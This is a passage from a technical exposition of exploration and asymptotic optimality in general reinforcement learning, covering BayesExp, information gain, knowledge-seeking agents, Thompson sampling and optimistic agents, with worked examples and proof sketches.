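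One such modification also rules out weak optimality. After each history, the environment calculates, to within 0.01, the probability that the policy chooses up. If the result is at most 1/2, up earns 1 and down earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The policy then chooses the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51 at every step, so its value never exceeds 0.51. The optimal value is 1, so the gap is always at least 0.49, which rules out all three kinds of asymptotic optimality. The environment is deterministic because the rewards depend only on the history and the action.

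*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same idea to show that no program can calculate the universal prior for sequences of bits. If one could, another program could use it to write a sequence in which each new bit has probability at most 50% under the prior, given the bits before it. Each bit would then at least halve the probability of the sequence so far, leaving the first 20 bits with a probability below one in a million. But the prior gives every computable sequence a probability that stays above some positive constant, so no such program exists. The paper also constructs a weakly optimal agent whose actions a program can approximate ever better, but with no way to tell when the approximation is correct.

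Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the result matters much in practice. The environment that defeats a given policy is one specific environment, about as complex as the policy, and the world is not usually designed to defeat one particular agent. They think the problem is more serious if the environment contains another learning agent, because each agent might then have to keep becoming more complex than the other.

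For smaller classes, a program with a source of random numbers can run the burst agent. Lattimore and Hutter require only that a program can list the class and that every environment in it is computable. The agent can then test the environments in order, and each test finishes. Every finite class of computable environments meets these conditions, as does the class of deterministic finite-state Markov decision processes with rational rewards.

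In larger classes of this kind, the agent may have to settle for nearly optimal actions. Leike shows that exactly optimal actions can be incomputable even in a known computable environment, but that a program can always find actions within a given tolerance of optimal. The agent remains weakly optimal if the tolerance shrinks to zero over time. The environment in which this program fails is computable but lies outside the class the program was written for.

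## Exploring when there is enough to learn

The burst agent explores at scheduled times, however much it has learned about its environment. It also fails in stochastic environments. A Bayesian posterior helps with both problems. It shifts gradually as noisy evidence accumulates, and an agent can calculate in advance how far a policy is likely to shift it. The agent can then explore only when it expects to learn enough.

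### Information gain

When the history grows from h to h′, the agent's information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its new posterior weights from its old ones,

Σ_ν w(ν | h′) · log₂( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ),

measured in bits. Suppose again that two environments are equally likely, and that an action earns 1 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. A single try moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, in one direction or the other, for a gain of about 0.28 bits. Certainty would be worth 1 bit.

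Leike defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the weights, −Σ w log₂ w, which measures how uncertain the agent is. The two definitions can disagree about a single percept, since a surprise can leave the agent more uncertain than before, while the divergence is never negative. Their expected values are equal. For a policy π followed over a given number of steps, the expected gain is

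G_π(h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · D_π(ν, ξ | h),

where D_π(ν, ξ | h) is the divergence between the predictions of ν and those of the mixture ξ about what the agent will perceive if it follows π. A policy is therefore informative when plausible environments disagree about its results.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that ignores reward and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Unlike AIXI, it does not need a teacher to supply rewards. It maximises the entropy of its percepts under ξ, so it seeks percepts it cannot predict. In deterministic environments, maximising this entropy is the same as maximising information gain, because an agent that knew its environment could predict everything.

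In stochastic environments, the two goals differ. In the 2013 MIRI interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. A frame of 1,000 random black and white pixels has 1,000 bits of entropy, but watching it yields no information gain if every plausible environment predicts the same noise.

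Entropy can also mislead an agent in environments that may stop producing percepts, and the class normally used for AIXI includes such environments. In Leike's example, action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both. The entropy formula gives about 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent prefers β even though it learns nothing from it. This error occurs because the percept probabilities do not sum to 1. Rescaling them so that they do gives 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

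In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced entropy with information gain. Their agent follows the policy with the highest G_π(h). They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps, where little would be left to learn. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which a Bayes-optimal agent may never do.

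A short inequality explains the difference. Every term in the sum for G_π(h) is nonnegative, so the term for the true environment μ cannot exceed the whole sum. Write G*(h) for the highest expected gain of any policy. Then for every policy π,

w(μ | h) · D_π(μ, ξ | h) ≤ G*(h).

The posterior weight of μ stays above zero with probability 1, so if the agent explores until G*(h) is close to zero, the mixture must predict the results of every policy almost correctly over the steps considered.

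### The BayesExp algorithm

A purely knowledge-seeking agent never uses what it learns to collect reward. Lattimore combined it with a Bayes-optimal agent in an algorithm called BayesExp. The designer chooses thresholds ε_1, ε_2, … that decrease towards zero, and the agent repeats three steps:

1. At time t, it calculates G*(h_t), the most information that any policy is expected to gain over the next H_t(ε_t) steps.
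2. If G*(h_t) is greater than ε_t, it follows the policy that achieves this gain for H_t(ε_t) steps, a full effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action and returns to the first step.

In the earlier bandit example, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the second arm. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and this arm either always gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.005, or always gives 0. One pull would reveal which environment the agent is in, for an expected information gain of about 0.045 bits. If the exploration threshold is ε_t = t^(−1/4), it falls below this value at about step 235,000, and BayesExp begins an exploration phase of 308 steps.

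The first informative pull removes all the uncertainty, so for the rest of the phase the knowledge-seeking policy has no reason to prefer either arm, and the agent may keep pulling a worthless one. After that phase it never explores again, whereas the burst agent would keep exploring this bandit forever.

In the class of all computable environments, some doubt always remains because some environments match the history so far but are about to change. BayesExp therefore has to keep returning to exploration as its threshold falls, but it can explore more selectively than a random schedule. For example, random exploration bursts at rate 1/(t ln t) can miss rare, recurring windows of reward. Suppose the true environment μ has such windows and a posterior weight of 0.001, and no other plausible environment predicts the reward. During a window, D_π(μ, ξ | h) is about 10 bits for a policy that tries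 the right action, so the expected information gain is at least 0.01 bits. Once ε_t falls below 0.01, the agent starts exploring in the window.

### Why Bayes-optimal actions become good enough

As Leike states Lattimore's theorem, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of stochastic environments if the effective horizon never shrinks over time and

H_t(ε_t)/ε_t

grows more slowly than t. The proof has to show that the agent's Bayes-optimal actions are nearly optimal in μ, and that exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time.

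The inequality above covers the first part. When the agent is not exploring, G*(h_t) is at most ε_t, so D_π(μ, ξ | h_t) is at most ε_t/w(μ | h_t) for every policy π. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on probabilities: μ and ξ cannot differ by more than

√( (ln 2)/2 · ε_t/w(μ | h_t) )

in the probability of any event within the horizon. If ε_t is 0.0001 and the posterior weight of μ is 0.1, this is about 0.019. Adding at most ε_t for rewards beyond the horizon, the agent estimates the value of every policy to within about 0.019.

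The policy that looks best under ξ is then worse than the truly best policy by at most twice that error, or about 0.04. This loss goes to zero as ε_t does.

### How much time exploration takes

The condition on H_t(ε_t)/ε_t comes from the second part, and a short calculation shows how. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the agent cannot expect to gain more information in total than the entropy of its prior. Every exploration phase that starts by time n has an expected gain of more than ε_n, since the thresholds only decrease. The expected number of these phases is therefore at most the prior's entropy divided by ε_n. Each lasts at most H_n(ε_n) steps, so the expected number of exploratory steps is at most

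entropy · H_n(ε_n)/ε_n.

As a share of n steps, this goes to zero exactly when H_n(ε_n)/ε_n grows more slowly than n.

For example, suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, γ is 0.99 and the threshold stays at 0.1 for the first million steps. The agent expects at most 100 phases of 230 steps each, or 23,000 exploratory steps, which is 2.3% of the total.

With the falling threshold ε_t = t^(−1/4), the same prior and discount give these bounds:

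| Steps so far | Threshold ε_t | Phase length | Expected phases, at most | Share of time exploring, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.032 | 344 | 316 | 11% |
| 10^9 | 0.0056 | 516 | 1,778 | 0.09% |
| 10^12 | 0.001 | 688 | 10,000 | 0.0007% |

A threshold of 1/t would fall too fast, because H_t(ε_t)/ε_t would be about 100·t·ln t and the bound would allow the agent to explore all the time.

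These expected numbers are averages over all the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by its prior. In the true environment μ, the bound is weaker by a factor of 1/w(μ), because ξ gives every event at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If the prior consists of 1,024 equally likely environments, its entropy is 10 bits and 1/w(μ) is 1,024. The bound of 100 phases then becomes 102,400 phases, or about 24 million steps, so it does not limit exploration in the first million steps. The factor allows for an unlucky true environment, in which the agent may repeatedly expect to gain 0.1 bits but gain less, because its expectation includes false environments that would produce more informative results than μ does.

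Since 1/w(μ) is a constant, it does not affect the limit. The calculation also extends from averages to individual histories. Let S be the sum of the expected gains that the agent calculates at the start of each phase. S has a finite expectation under ξ, so it is finite with probability 1 under ξ, and therefore under μ as well. At most S/ε_n phases start by time n, and the share of time spent exploring goes to zero with probability 1.

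The Alignment Forum post *entropic regret i deterministic mdps* accounts for regret in a similar way. It gives a lower bound on the information gained in each episode of posterior sampling (another name for Thompson sampling) in terms of the expected regret, so the total regret depends on the entropy of the prior.

The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, but the universal prior 2^−K(ν) has infinite entropy. For example, environments that differ only in the step n at which they change have universal weights of at least a constant times 1/(n(log n)²), and weights that fall this slowly have infinite entropy. Dividing each weight by K(ν)² makes the entropy finite while still giving every environment a positive weight and favouring simple ones.

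If the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed ε, a designer can make ε_t fall slowly enough to satisfy the theorem. Leike and Hutter point out that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. For the discount weights e^(−√k)/√k, the threshold t^(−1/4) still works, though with an entropy of 10 bits the bound on exploration exceeds 100% at a million steps. For 1/(k(k+1)), no threshold works because the horizon is proportional to t. BayesExp is deterministic if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it cannot be strongly optimal. Inq avoids this obstacle by exploring with a probability set by information gain.

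### Counting errors in finite classes

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) bounds the agent's sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which its value is more than ε below the optimal value, for a finite class of K environments. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, under geometric discounting, a fixed ε and a uniform prior over the environments.

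This version of BayesExp measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of predictions assign to any event. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this distance is bounded. The agent considers the Bayes-optimal policy and the best policy for each environment it has not ruled out. If some remaining environment's predictions for one of these policies differ from the mixture's by more than ε/4, the agent spends d steps following the policy with the largest difference, where d is the horizon H_t(ε/12). Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action.

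The agent also keeps a score for each environment. During exploration, it adds the squared distance between that environment's predictions and the mixture's, and it discards the environment when the score exceeds ln(4K/δ²). The score does not directly measure how well the environment has predicted the data, but an environment whose predictions keep differing from the mixture's is probably false. This is because, on the policy that the agent follows, the mixture's predictions quickly approach those of μ, so the score of μ stays below the limit with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

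Each exploration phase adds at least (ε/4)² to the score of some remaining environment. With K scores and a fixed limit on each, there are at most about (16K/ε²) · ln(4K/δ²) phases. The agent can also have a low value while following the Bayes-optimal policy, if it is likely to start exploring soon. That cannot happen often without exploration actually starting, and Lattimore and Hutter allow 400K/ε² in place of 16K/ε² for such periods. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most

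416 · K · d/ε² · ln(4K/δ²) steps.

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, d is 477 steps. The bound is about 320 million steps for two environments and 290 billion for 1,024. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the constant is large, but the algorithm does not use it.

Much of the rest of the bound is unavoidable. They describe a class in which every algorithm must make at least a constant times

K · H/ε² · ln(K/δ)

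errors in some environment, where H is the half-weight horizon, 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ only by a factor of log(1/ε), which comes from using the longer horizon d in the upper one. With equal prior weights, K is also 1/w(μ). The extra factor in the true environment is therefore not just a weakness of the entropy calculation, since no algorithm can avoid a factor of K in every class.

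The lower bound uses a class of environments with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one that gives either 1 or 0. In environment k, the risky action gives 1 slightly less than half the time until a certain date, and slightly more than half the time afterwards. (The printed formula reverses the direction of the change, but the error count requires this version.) The dates for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on are far apart. After each date, the agent has to check whether the change has happened, which it can only do by taking the risky action. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes about (1/ε²) · ln(K/δ) tries. If the true environment is the last one to change, almost all of these tries are errors, and the agent has to repeat the check about K times. To bring in the discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter then make each choice take longer to have an effect and make its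 consequences last longer.

BayesExp learns faster when the environments are easy to tell apart. Lattimore and Hutter show this for bandits with γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward. In environment k, arm k gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, and every other arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ_k. The number of errors is at most the sum of (4/Δ_k²) · ln(K/δ²) over the false environments. For ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 7,500 errors if every Δ_k is 0.2, and about 1,900 if every Δ_k is 0.4. The general bound is 4 million in both cases. An earlier algorithm by Lattimore, Hutter and Peter Sunehag compared only two environments in each exploration phase and ignored all observations except rewards.

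None of these bounds carries over to the class of all computable environments, which is infinite. Lattimore and Hutter noted that no single bound can hold for every environment in such a class, but they expected that bounds depending on the particular environment could still hold in the limit.

### An agent that a program can approximate

No program can be weakly optimal in all computable environments, so BayesExp cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter asked whether a program could approximate such an agent. A function is limit-computable if, for each input, some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value. The program need not indicate when it has reached that value.

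The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, shows the difference. No program can solve it in general. But a program can output "never stops", run the given program, and change its output if the given program stops. The output changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it remains "never stops", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal model, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything beyond it.

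BayesExp may not meet this standard, because it requires exactly optimal policies. When two actions have equal value, successive approximations may switch between them forever without converging on a choice. In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed whether BayesExp is limit-computable as an open question, and expected that it is not.

They avoided the problem by accepting slightly worse actions. Their agent uses the same rule for deciding when to explore, but its reward-seeking policy at time t only has to be within 2^−t of optimal, and its knowledge-seeking policy within ε_t/2. A program can then settle on an action, because near ties no longer matter. The loss of 2^−t vanishes over time. Each exploration phase still has an expected gain of at least ε_t/2, so the bound on the number of phases at most doubles, and the proof of weak optimality still holds.

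The agent is therefore limit-computable and weakly optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments, provided that the thresholds are computable and meet the same condition on the horizon.

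## Thompson sampling and optimism

Unlike BayesExp, Thompson sampling and optimism have no rule for when to stop collecting reward and explore. Both always follow a policy that is optimal in some environment the agent still considers possible. Thompson sampling picks that environment at random from the posterior, while an optimistic agent picks the one with the highest optimal value.

### Acting on a random draw

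William Thompson proposed his method for bandits in 1933. In the version that Leike and colleagues use for general environments, the designer chooses numbers ε_1, ε_2, … that decrease towards zero, and the agent repeats two steps:

1. At time t, it draws an environment ρ, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps, a full effective horizon.

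In the earlier bandit with p = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the second arm. Under Thompson sampling, each draw has a 0.5% chance of producing the environment in which that arm gives a reward of 1, and when it does, the agent pulls the arm. With phases of 459 steps, the first such draw takes 200 draws on average, or about 92,000 steps. If the arm actually gives 0, the agent loses at most one phase of reward and never draws the mistaken environment again.

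Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of stochastic environments. Unlike Lattimore's theorem for BayesExp, their theorem has no condition on the discount function. It covers the discount 1/(k(k+1)), under which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Under this discount, a bad phase can last many times the agent's age, but optimality in mean only requires such phases to become improbable.

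Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010, with a new draw at every step. They proved that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes and under strong assumptions about the posterior.

### Good, overrated and underrated environments

Leike explains the theorem by describing three kinds of environment that the agent might draw. A good environment has an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment μ. An overrated environment has a higher optimal value than μ, and an underrated one has a lower optimal value.

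Suppose that μ is a bandit whose three arms always give rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0. An overrated environment has the same rewards for the first two arms, but its third arm gives 1. If the agent draws this environment, it pulls the third arm, receives 0 and rules the environment out. In an underrated environment, the first arm gives 0.3 and the others give 0. If the agent draws this environment, it pulls the first arm and learns nothing, because that arm also gives 0.3 in μ. But the agent also sometimes draws μ and pulls the second arm, and the reward of 0.6 rules out the underrated environment.

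The posterior weight of the true environment μ stays above zero, so the agent keeps drawing good environments. Leike says this argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic classes. In stochastic classes, low rewards may be due to bad luck, which makes it hard to say how much evidence a bad policy produces, so the general proof uses a different argument.

### How the proof works

The proof measures disagreement by total variation distance. Write D(ρ, ξ | h) for the distance between the predictions of ρ and those of the mixture ξ about what the agent will experience if it continues with Thompson sampling. The posterior average of this distance is

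F(h) = Σ_ρ w(ρ | h) · D(ρ, ξ | h).

With Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of D, this would be the expected information gain.

The first step is to show that F goes to zero in mean. If ρ were the true environment, the predictions of ξ would merge with those of ρ, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The expectation of F under ξ is the prior-weighted average of its expectations under each ρ, so it goes to zero. The expectation under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so it also goes to zero.

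When F is small, most of the posterior weight is on environments whose predictions are close to those of ξ. The true environment μ is one of them, so the agent probably draws an environment ρ whose predictions about the results of Thompson sampling are close to those of μ.

The proof must then extend this agreement to the optimal policies. At late times, nearly all the posterior weight lies on a finite set of environments whose weights never fall below a positive number w_min. The next effective horizon spans at most two phases, and the agent draws any given environment ν in this set for both with probability at least w_min². The difference between ρ's and μ's predictions about Thompson sampling is therefore at least w_min² times their difference about ν's optimal policy. If w_min is 0.1 and their predictions about Thompson sampling differ by at most 0.0001, then ρ and μ agree about ν's optimal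 policy to within 0.01.

The result follows by comparing values. The best policy for μ has almost as high a value in ρ as in μ, and the best policy for ρ has at least as high a value in ρ. The best policy for ρ has almost the same value in μ as in ρ, so it is nearly optimal in μ.

### A gap in the middle of a phase

This argument works at the moment the agent draws an environment. In the middle of a phase, the agent's actions may already reveal which environment it drew, and the probability that it is following another environment's policy can then be zero. The theorem can fail for this reason if ε_t falls quickly.

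Suppose the class contains only μ and ρ, with equal prior weights, and that γ = 0.9 and ε_t = t^(−4). From step 100 onwards, the agent chooses α or β at the start of each phase, and every step normally earns 1/2. If it chooses β, a third action, which earns 1 in μ and 0 in ρ, becomes available in the second half of the phase. In both environments, the first reward after choosing β at step t is 0 with probability 20/t². If the agent chooses α instead, this probability is 0 in μ and 40/t² in ρ.

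The extra reward in μ comes so late in the phase that its discounted value is smaller than the loss from this risk. The best policy for μ therefore starts with α, while the best policy for ρ starts with β and avoids the third action. Neither policy ever tests the third action, and the small risks provide almost no evidence. The posterior weight of ρ stays above 0.49, so the agent draws ρ in nearly half of all phases. In the second half of each of these, it earns 1/2 when it could earn 1. The expected gap does not go to zero, and the average gap stays near 1/8. (A larger class may contain environments that would lead the agent to test the third action.)

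A fixed ε avoids the problem. At every step of a phase, more than a fraction ε of the discount weight at the start of the phase still remains, so the expected gap at that step is less than 1/ε times the expected gap at the start. An agent that looks further ahead than one phase still has a positive probability of drawing the same environment several times in a row, so the rest of the proof holds for any countable class and any discount function.

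### A path that the agent keeps trying

Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, using a class of environments ν_∞, ν_1, ν_2, … and geometric discounting. At a home state, the action β earns 1/2 and keeps the agent there, while the action α earns 0 and leads to a second state. From the second state, β earns 0 and leads home. In ν_∞, choosing α again earns 0 and leads to a third state, from which the agent needs another step without reward to get home. In ν_k, from step k onwards, choosing α in the second state leads to a reward of 1 at every step.

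Suppose ν_∞ is the true environment. The agent cannot rule out ν_k until it has chosen α twice in a row after step k. Until then the posterior weight of ν_k is at least its prior weight, so with probability 1 the agent eventually draws ν_k and tries the path. The failed attempt rules out ν_k and every environment whose path should have opened earlier, but others remain, so the agent tries the path infinitely often.

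After the first α, the best continuation in ν_∞ is to go home at once, which has value γ/2. The agent instead chooses α again, because it is still following the policy for ν_k, and its value is at most γ²/2. The gap is at least

γ/2 − γ²/2 = (γ − γ²)/2.

For γ = 0.9, the two values are 0.45 and 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045 on every attempt, however late it comes.

The attempts become rare. If ν_∞ has prior weight 1/2 and ν_k has 1/(2k(k+1)), then after a failed attempt at step s the remaining ν_k have a total posterior weight of 1/(s+2). After a failed attempt at step 1,000, this is about 0.1%, so each later draw has at most that chance of sending the agent down the path.

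Like the burst agent, Thompson sampling fails because it commits to a whole run of actions. If the agent made a new draw after the first α, it would almost certainly draw ν_∞ and go home. Leike and colleagues expect drawing at every step to give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function, though Leike considers it very inefficient in practice. In 2016 nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Cohen and colleagues later showed that Inq is.

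### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

Leike and colleagues left this question open in 2016, and no later paper appears to have answered it in general, though some prove convergence with probability 1 in narrower settings. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı, 2020) shows that the agent's choices identify the optimal action in the long run with probability 1 when there are countably many actions and regret, averaged over the prior, grows more slowly than time. *Note on Thompson sampling for large decision problems* (2019) proves that an approximate version of Thompson sampling eventually always selects an optimal strategy for smooth models with finitely many parameters. Leike and colleagues' proof does not cover such models because it divides by the prior probability of the true environment, which is zero when the parameters vary continuously.

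For the discount 1/(k(k+1)), the environments from Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof show that the average gap between the optimal value and the agent's value need not converge to zero. Taking the action down at every step from some t ≥ k to 2t leads to a better reward in ν_k but not in μ. The agent cannot rule out ν_k without completing such a run, so it draws such environments infinitely often. Each phase lasts longer than all the steps before it (99t steps for a phase starting at step t, with ε = 0.01), so the agent completes the run, and its average gap in μ returns to at least 1/64 each time. Optimality in mean still holds because these draws become improbable.

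With geometric discounting and a fixed ε, the answer appears to be yes. All phases then have the same length, and the posterior probability of drawing a bad environment goes to zero with probability 1. By a version of the law of large numbers, the share of the agent's time spent in bad phases also goes to zero.

### Searching half the arms for a tiny gain

Thompson sampling can give up far more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit with n + 1 arms. The agent knows that the first arm gives a reward slightly less than 1. One of the other n arms gives a reward of exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent considers each of these n arms equally likely to be the best one.

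Suppose there are 100 candidates, the first arm gives a reward of 0.999 and γ is 0.99. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever and loses 0.001 per step. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because it is not the best arm in any environment. The agent tries the candidates in random order and pulls about 50 worthless arms before it finds the best one. Even if it makes a new draw after every pull, its expected value at the start is only about 0.63, compared with 0.999 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Without discounting, the agent would need about 50,000 steps to recover the loss, or about 23 million if it keeps pulling each worthless arm for a phase of 459 steps.

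The Bayes-optimal agent's gap of 0.001 never closes, however, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The search is the price of closing it.

The prior can also make Thompson sampling behave almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal agent. The larger class normally used for AIXI contains the mixture ξ itself as an environment. If ξ has a prior weight of 0.999, its posterior weight stays at 0.999, and the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99.9% of its phases. The agent is still optimal in mean, but it may take correspondingly longer to correct a mistake.

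### Why optimism works

An optimistic agent does not draw at random. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, explain the principle by giving a condition under which AIXI itself is strongly optimal. Suppose that at all late times the optimal value under ξ is at least the optimal value in μ. Then AIXI's policy π satisfies

V^π_μ ≈ V^π_ξ = V*_ξ ≥ V*_μ.

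The approximation follows from on-policy convergence, and the equality holds because AIXI maximises value under ξ. If an agent expects at least as much reward as the best policy could earn, and correctly predicts its own reward, then it earns nearly the optimal amount. AIXI fails the first condition in Orseau's example, because it expects about 1/2 when it could earn 1.

A designer can make the condition easier to meet by giving the agent several priors. At each step the agent acts on whichever prior gives the highest value, so only one prior has to give a high enough value at any late time. Sunehag and Hutter suggest using priors based on several natural programming languages, which reduces the dependence on any one language but does not remove it.

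### The optimistic agent in finite classes

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, had earlier constructed an agent that applies optimism to the environments themselves. For a finite class of deterministic environments and geometric discounting, it works as follows:

1. Among all environments consistent with the history, the agent chooses the one with the highest optimal value.
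2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until a percept contradicts it.
3. It discards every environment that the history contradicts and returns to the first step.

The chosen environment keeps the highest optimal value until a percept contradicts it. If another consistent environment had a higher optimal value at a later step, it would have produced the same rewards up to that step. A policy that copied the agent until then and switched afterwards would therefore have had a higher value in that environment from the start, and the agent would have chosen that environment instead.

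Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so the agent eventually makes a final choice. From then on, it receives the rewards that the chosen environment predicts. The true environment is still in the class, so its optimal value is no higher than the agent's, and the agent is exactly optimal at every later step. This does not conflict with the theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, because that theorem depends on environments that can change at arbitrarily late times.

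The proof also limits the number of errors. If no contradiction occurs within the next effective horizon, the agent's value is within ε of optimal. Errors larger than ε can therefore occur only in the last stretch before a contradiction. For a class of K environments, their number is at most

(K − 1) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and 1,024 environments, this is about 236,000 steps. The bound for BayesExp in the same case is 290 billion steps, though that bound also covers stochastic environments.

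Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper improves the bound for environments built from separate laws, each of which predicts part of the next observation. For example, 10 fixed binary features allow 1,024 environments but need only 20 laws, two for each feature. A contradiction rules out a law and every environment that contains it. Since 10 laws must remain, at most 10 contradictions can occur, and the bound falls to about 2,300 steps.

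### Stochastic environments

In a stochastic class, the agent discards an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any environment assigns, because it cannot wait for an outright contradiction. The agent also chooses an environment again at every step, because noisy rewards can lower the value of the chosen environment without ruling it out.

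For a finite class of K environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove that the gap goes to zero with probability at least 1 − z(K − 1). The proof can fail only if the agent discards the true environment μ, which requires some false environment to make the history 1/z times as likely as μ does. The probability that a given false environment ever does this is at most z, so the probability that any of the K − 1 does is at most z(K − 1). If the agent never discards μ, every other environment either drops out or its predictions under the agent's policy converge to those of μ. The remaining environments' predictions of the agent's reward then converge too, and the optimistic argument applies.

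For 1,024 environments and 99% confidence, z has to be about 0.00001. The burst agent could never reject a model that gave an arm a 50% chance of reward when the true chance was 90%. Even at this strict threshold, the optimistic agent rejects it after about 31 pulls on average.

### Why the class must be finite or compact

In an infinite class, an optimistic agent may keep choosing a suboptimal action forever. Suppose action β always earns 1/2, and in environment k, action α earns 0 before step k and 1 from then on. In the true environment, α always earns 0. At each step t, environment t is still consistent with what the agent has seen, so the agent chooses α. It earns 0, which rules out environment t but not environment t + 1, so it chooses α again at the next step. This continues forever, and the gap stays at 1/2.

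Some infinite classes avoid this problem because finitely many environments approximate all the others closely enough. In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter measured the distance between two environments by the largest difference in value across all policies and histories. A class is compact if it is complete in this distance and, for any tolerance, has a finite set of members such that every environment in the class is within that tolerance of at least one of them. The agent can use this finite set to come within a chosen tolerance of optimal. The 2012 version instead retains every environment that lies within some radius of a plausible one, and shrinks the radius as evidence accumulates so that it reaches the optimum exactly.

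For arbitrary countable classes of deterministic environments, the agent in the 2015 paper adds environments gradually. The designer chooses a budget N(t) that grows without limit but more slowly than t. The agent adds the next environment on its list only while the number of contradictions so far is below the budget, and it never adds more than N(t) environments by time t. Sunehag and Hutter prove that this agent is weakly optimal when γ = 0 and note that the result extends to other values of γ.

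With a budget of √t, the agent in the example above would try α at most about 1,000 times in the first million steps. A small budget also delays when the agent can first consider the true environment. If that environment is 1,000th on the list, the agent cannot consider it before about step 1,000,000.

The method does not give weak optimality in countable stochastic classes. A new environment's predictions may differ from the others' for a very long time before there is enough evidence to decide between them, and no bound on that time is known. Sunehag and Hutter left this case open.

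### Information that neither method seeks

BayesExp explores to learn about the whole environment, including parts where little reward is possible. Sunehag and Hutter consider this irrational. If one option is known to return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is not worth investigating, however uncertain its exact return. They would allow an agent to choose a third option with a return between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, since it might be the best. Thompson sampling and optimism have this preference because they only follow policies that could be optimal. Unlike BayesExp, they therefore don't necessarily learn to predict the results of other policies.

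The restriction can also make learning less efficient. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, in an unknown order, and a third action gives no reward but reveals the order. An agent that knew the order would never take the third action, so neither method ever does, even if it would save many pulls of the worse arm. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* cites a similar result by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, that in some bandits whose arms share unknown parameters, the most efficient strategy has to take actions the agent already knows to be suboptimal.

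*Exploration Potential* (2016), also by Leike, proposes a measure of exploration that, unlike information gain, takes reward into account. Leike derived it from Thompson sampling and expressed it on the same scale as value, so an agent can compare it with the reward it would give up by exploring. The paper shows that exploring enough by this measure is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality.

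## Exploration probabilities that shrink to zero or stay fixed

The burst agent and Thompson sampling are not strongly optimal because they commit to long runs of actions. An agent that decides at every step whether to explore avoids this problem if its exploration probability goes to zero, but it must still find every opportunity that matters. The simplest approach is to make this probability depend only on time.

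### Why a clock is not enough

Suppose the agent explores at step t with probability p_t, independently of its other choices, and p_t goes to zero. A rate such as 1/t keeps the agent exploring forever, but no schedule that goes to zero gives strong optimality by itself. The argument is short, but none of the papers discussed so far includes it.

Assume that p_t is computable and that, when the agent is not exploring, it takes the best action for the simplest environment consistent with its history, as the burst agent does. Let action β always earn 1/2. Action α earns nothing, except at rare opportunities t_1, t_2, …. An agent that takes α at an opportunity earns 1 at that step and at each of the next 458 steps, whatever it does next. Because p_t goes to zero, we can choose each t_k late enough that p_t is at most 2^−k at that step.

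For p_t = 1/t, the opportunities can come at steps 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and so on. The expected number of times that the agent explores at an opportunity is then

1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + 1/8,192 + … = 1/1,024.

So with a probability of more than 99.9%, the agent never takes α when it would be rewarded. It tries α infinitely often at other times and gets no reward. This agrees with the simple model in which α is never rewarded, so the agent keeps that model forever. With γ = 0.99, taking α at an opportunity is worth about 0.995, while following the agent's own policy is worth about 0.5, so the gap returns to almost 1/2 at every opportunity.

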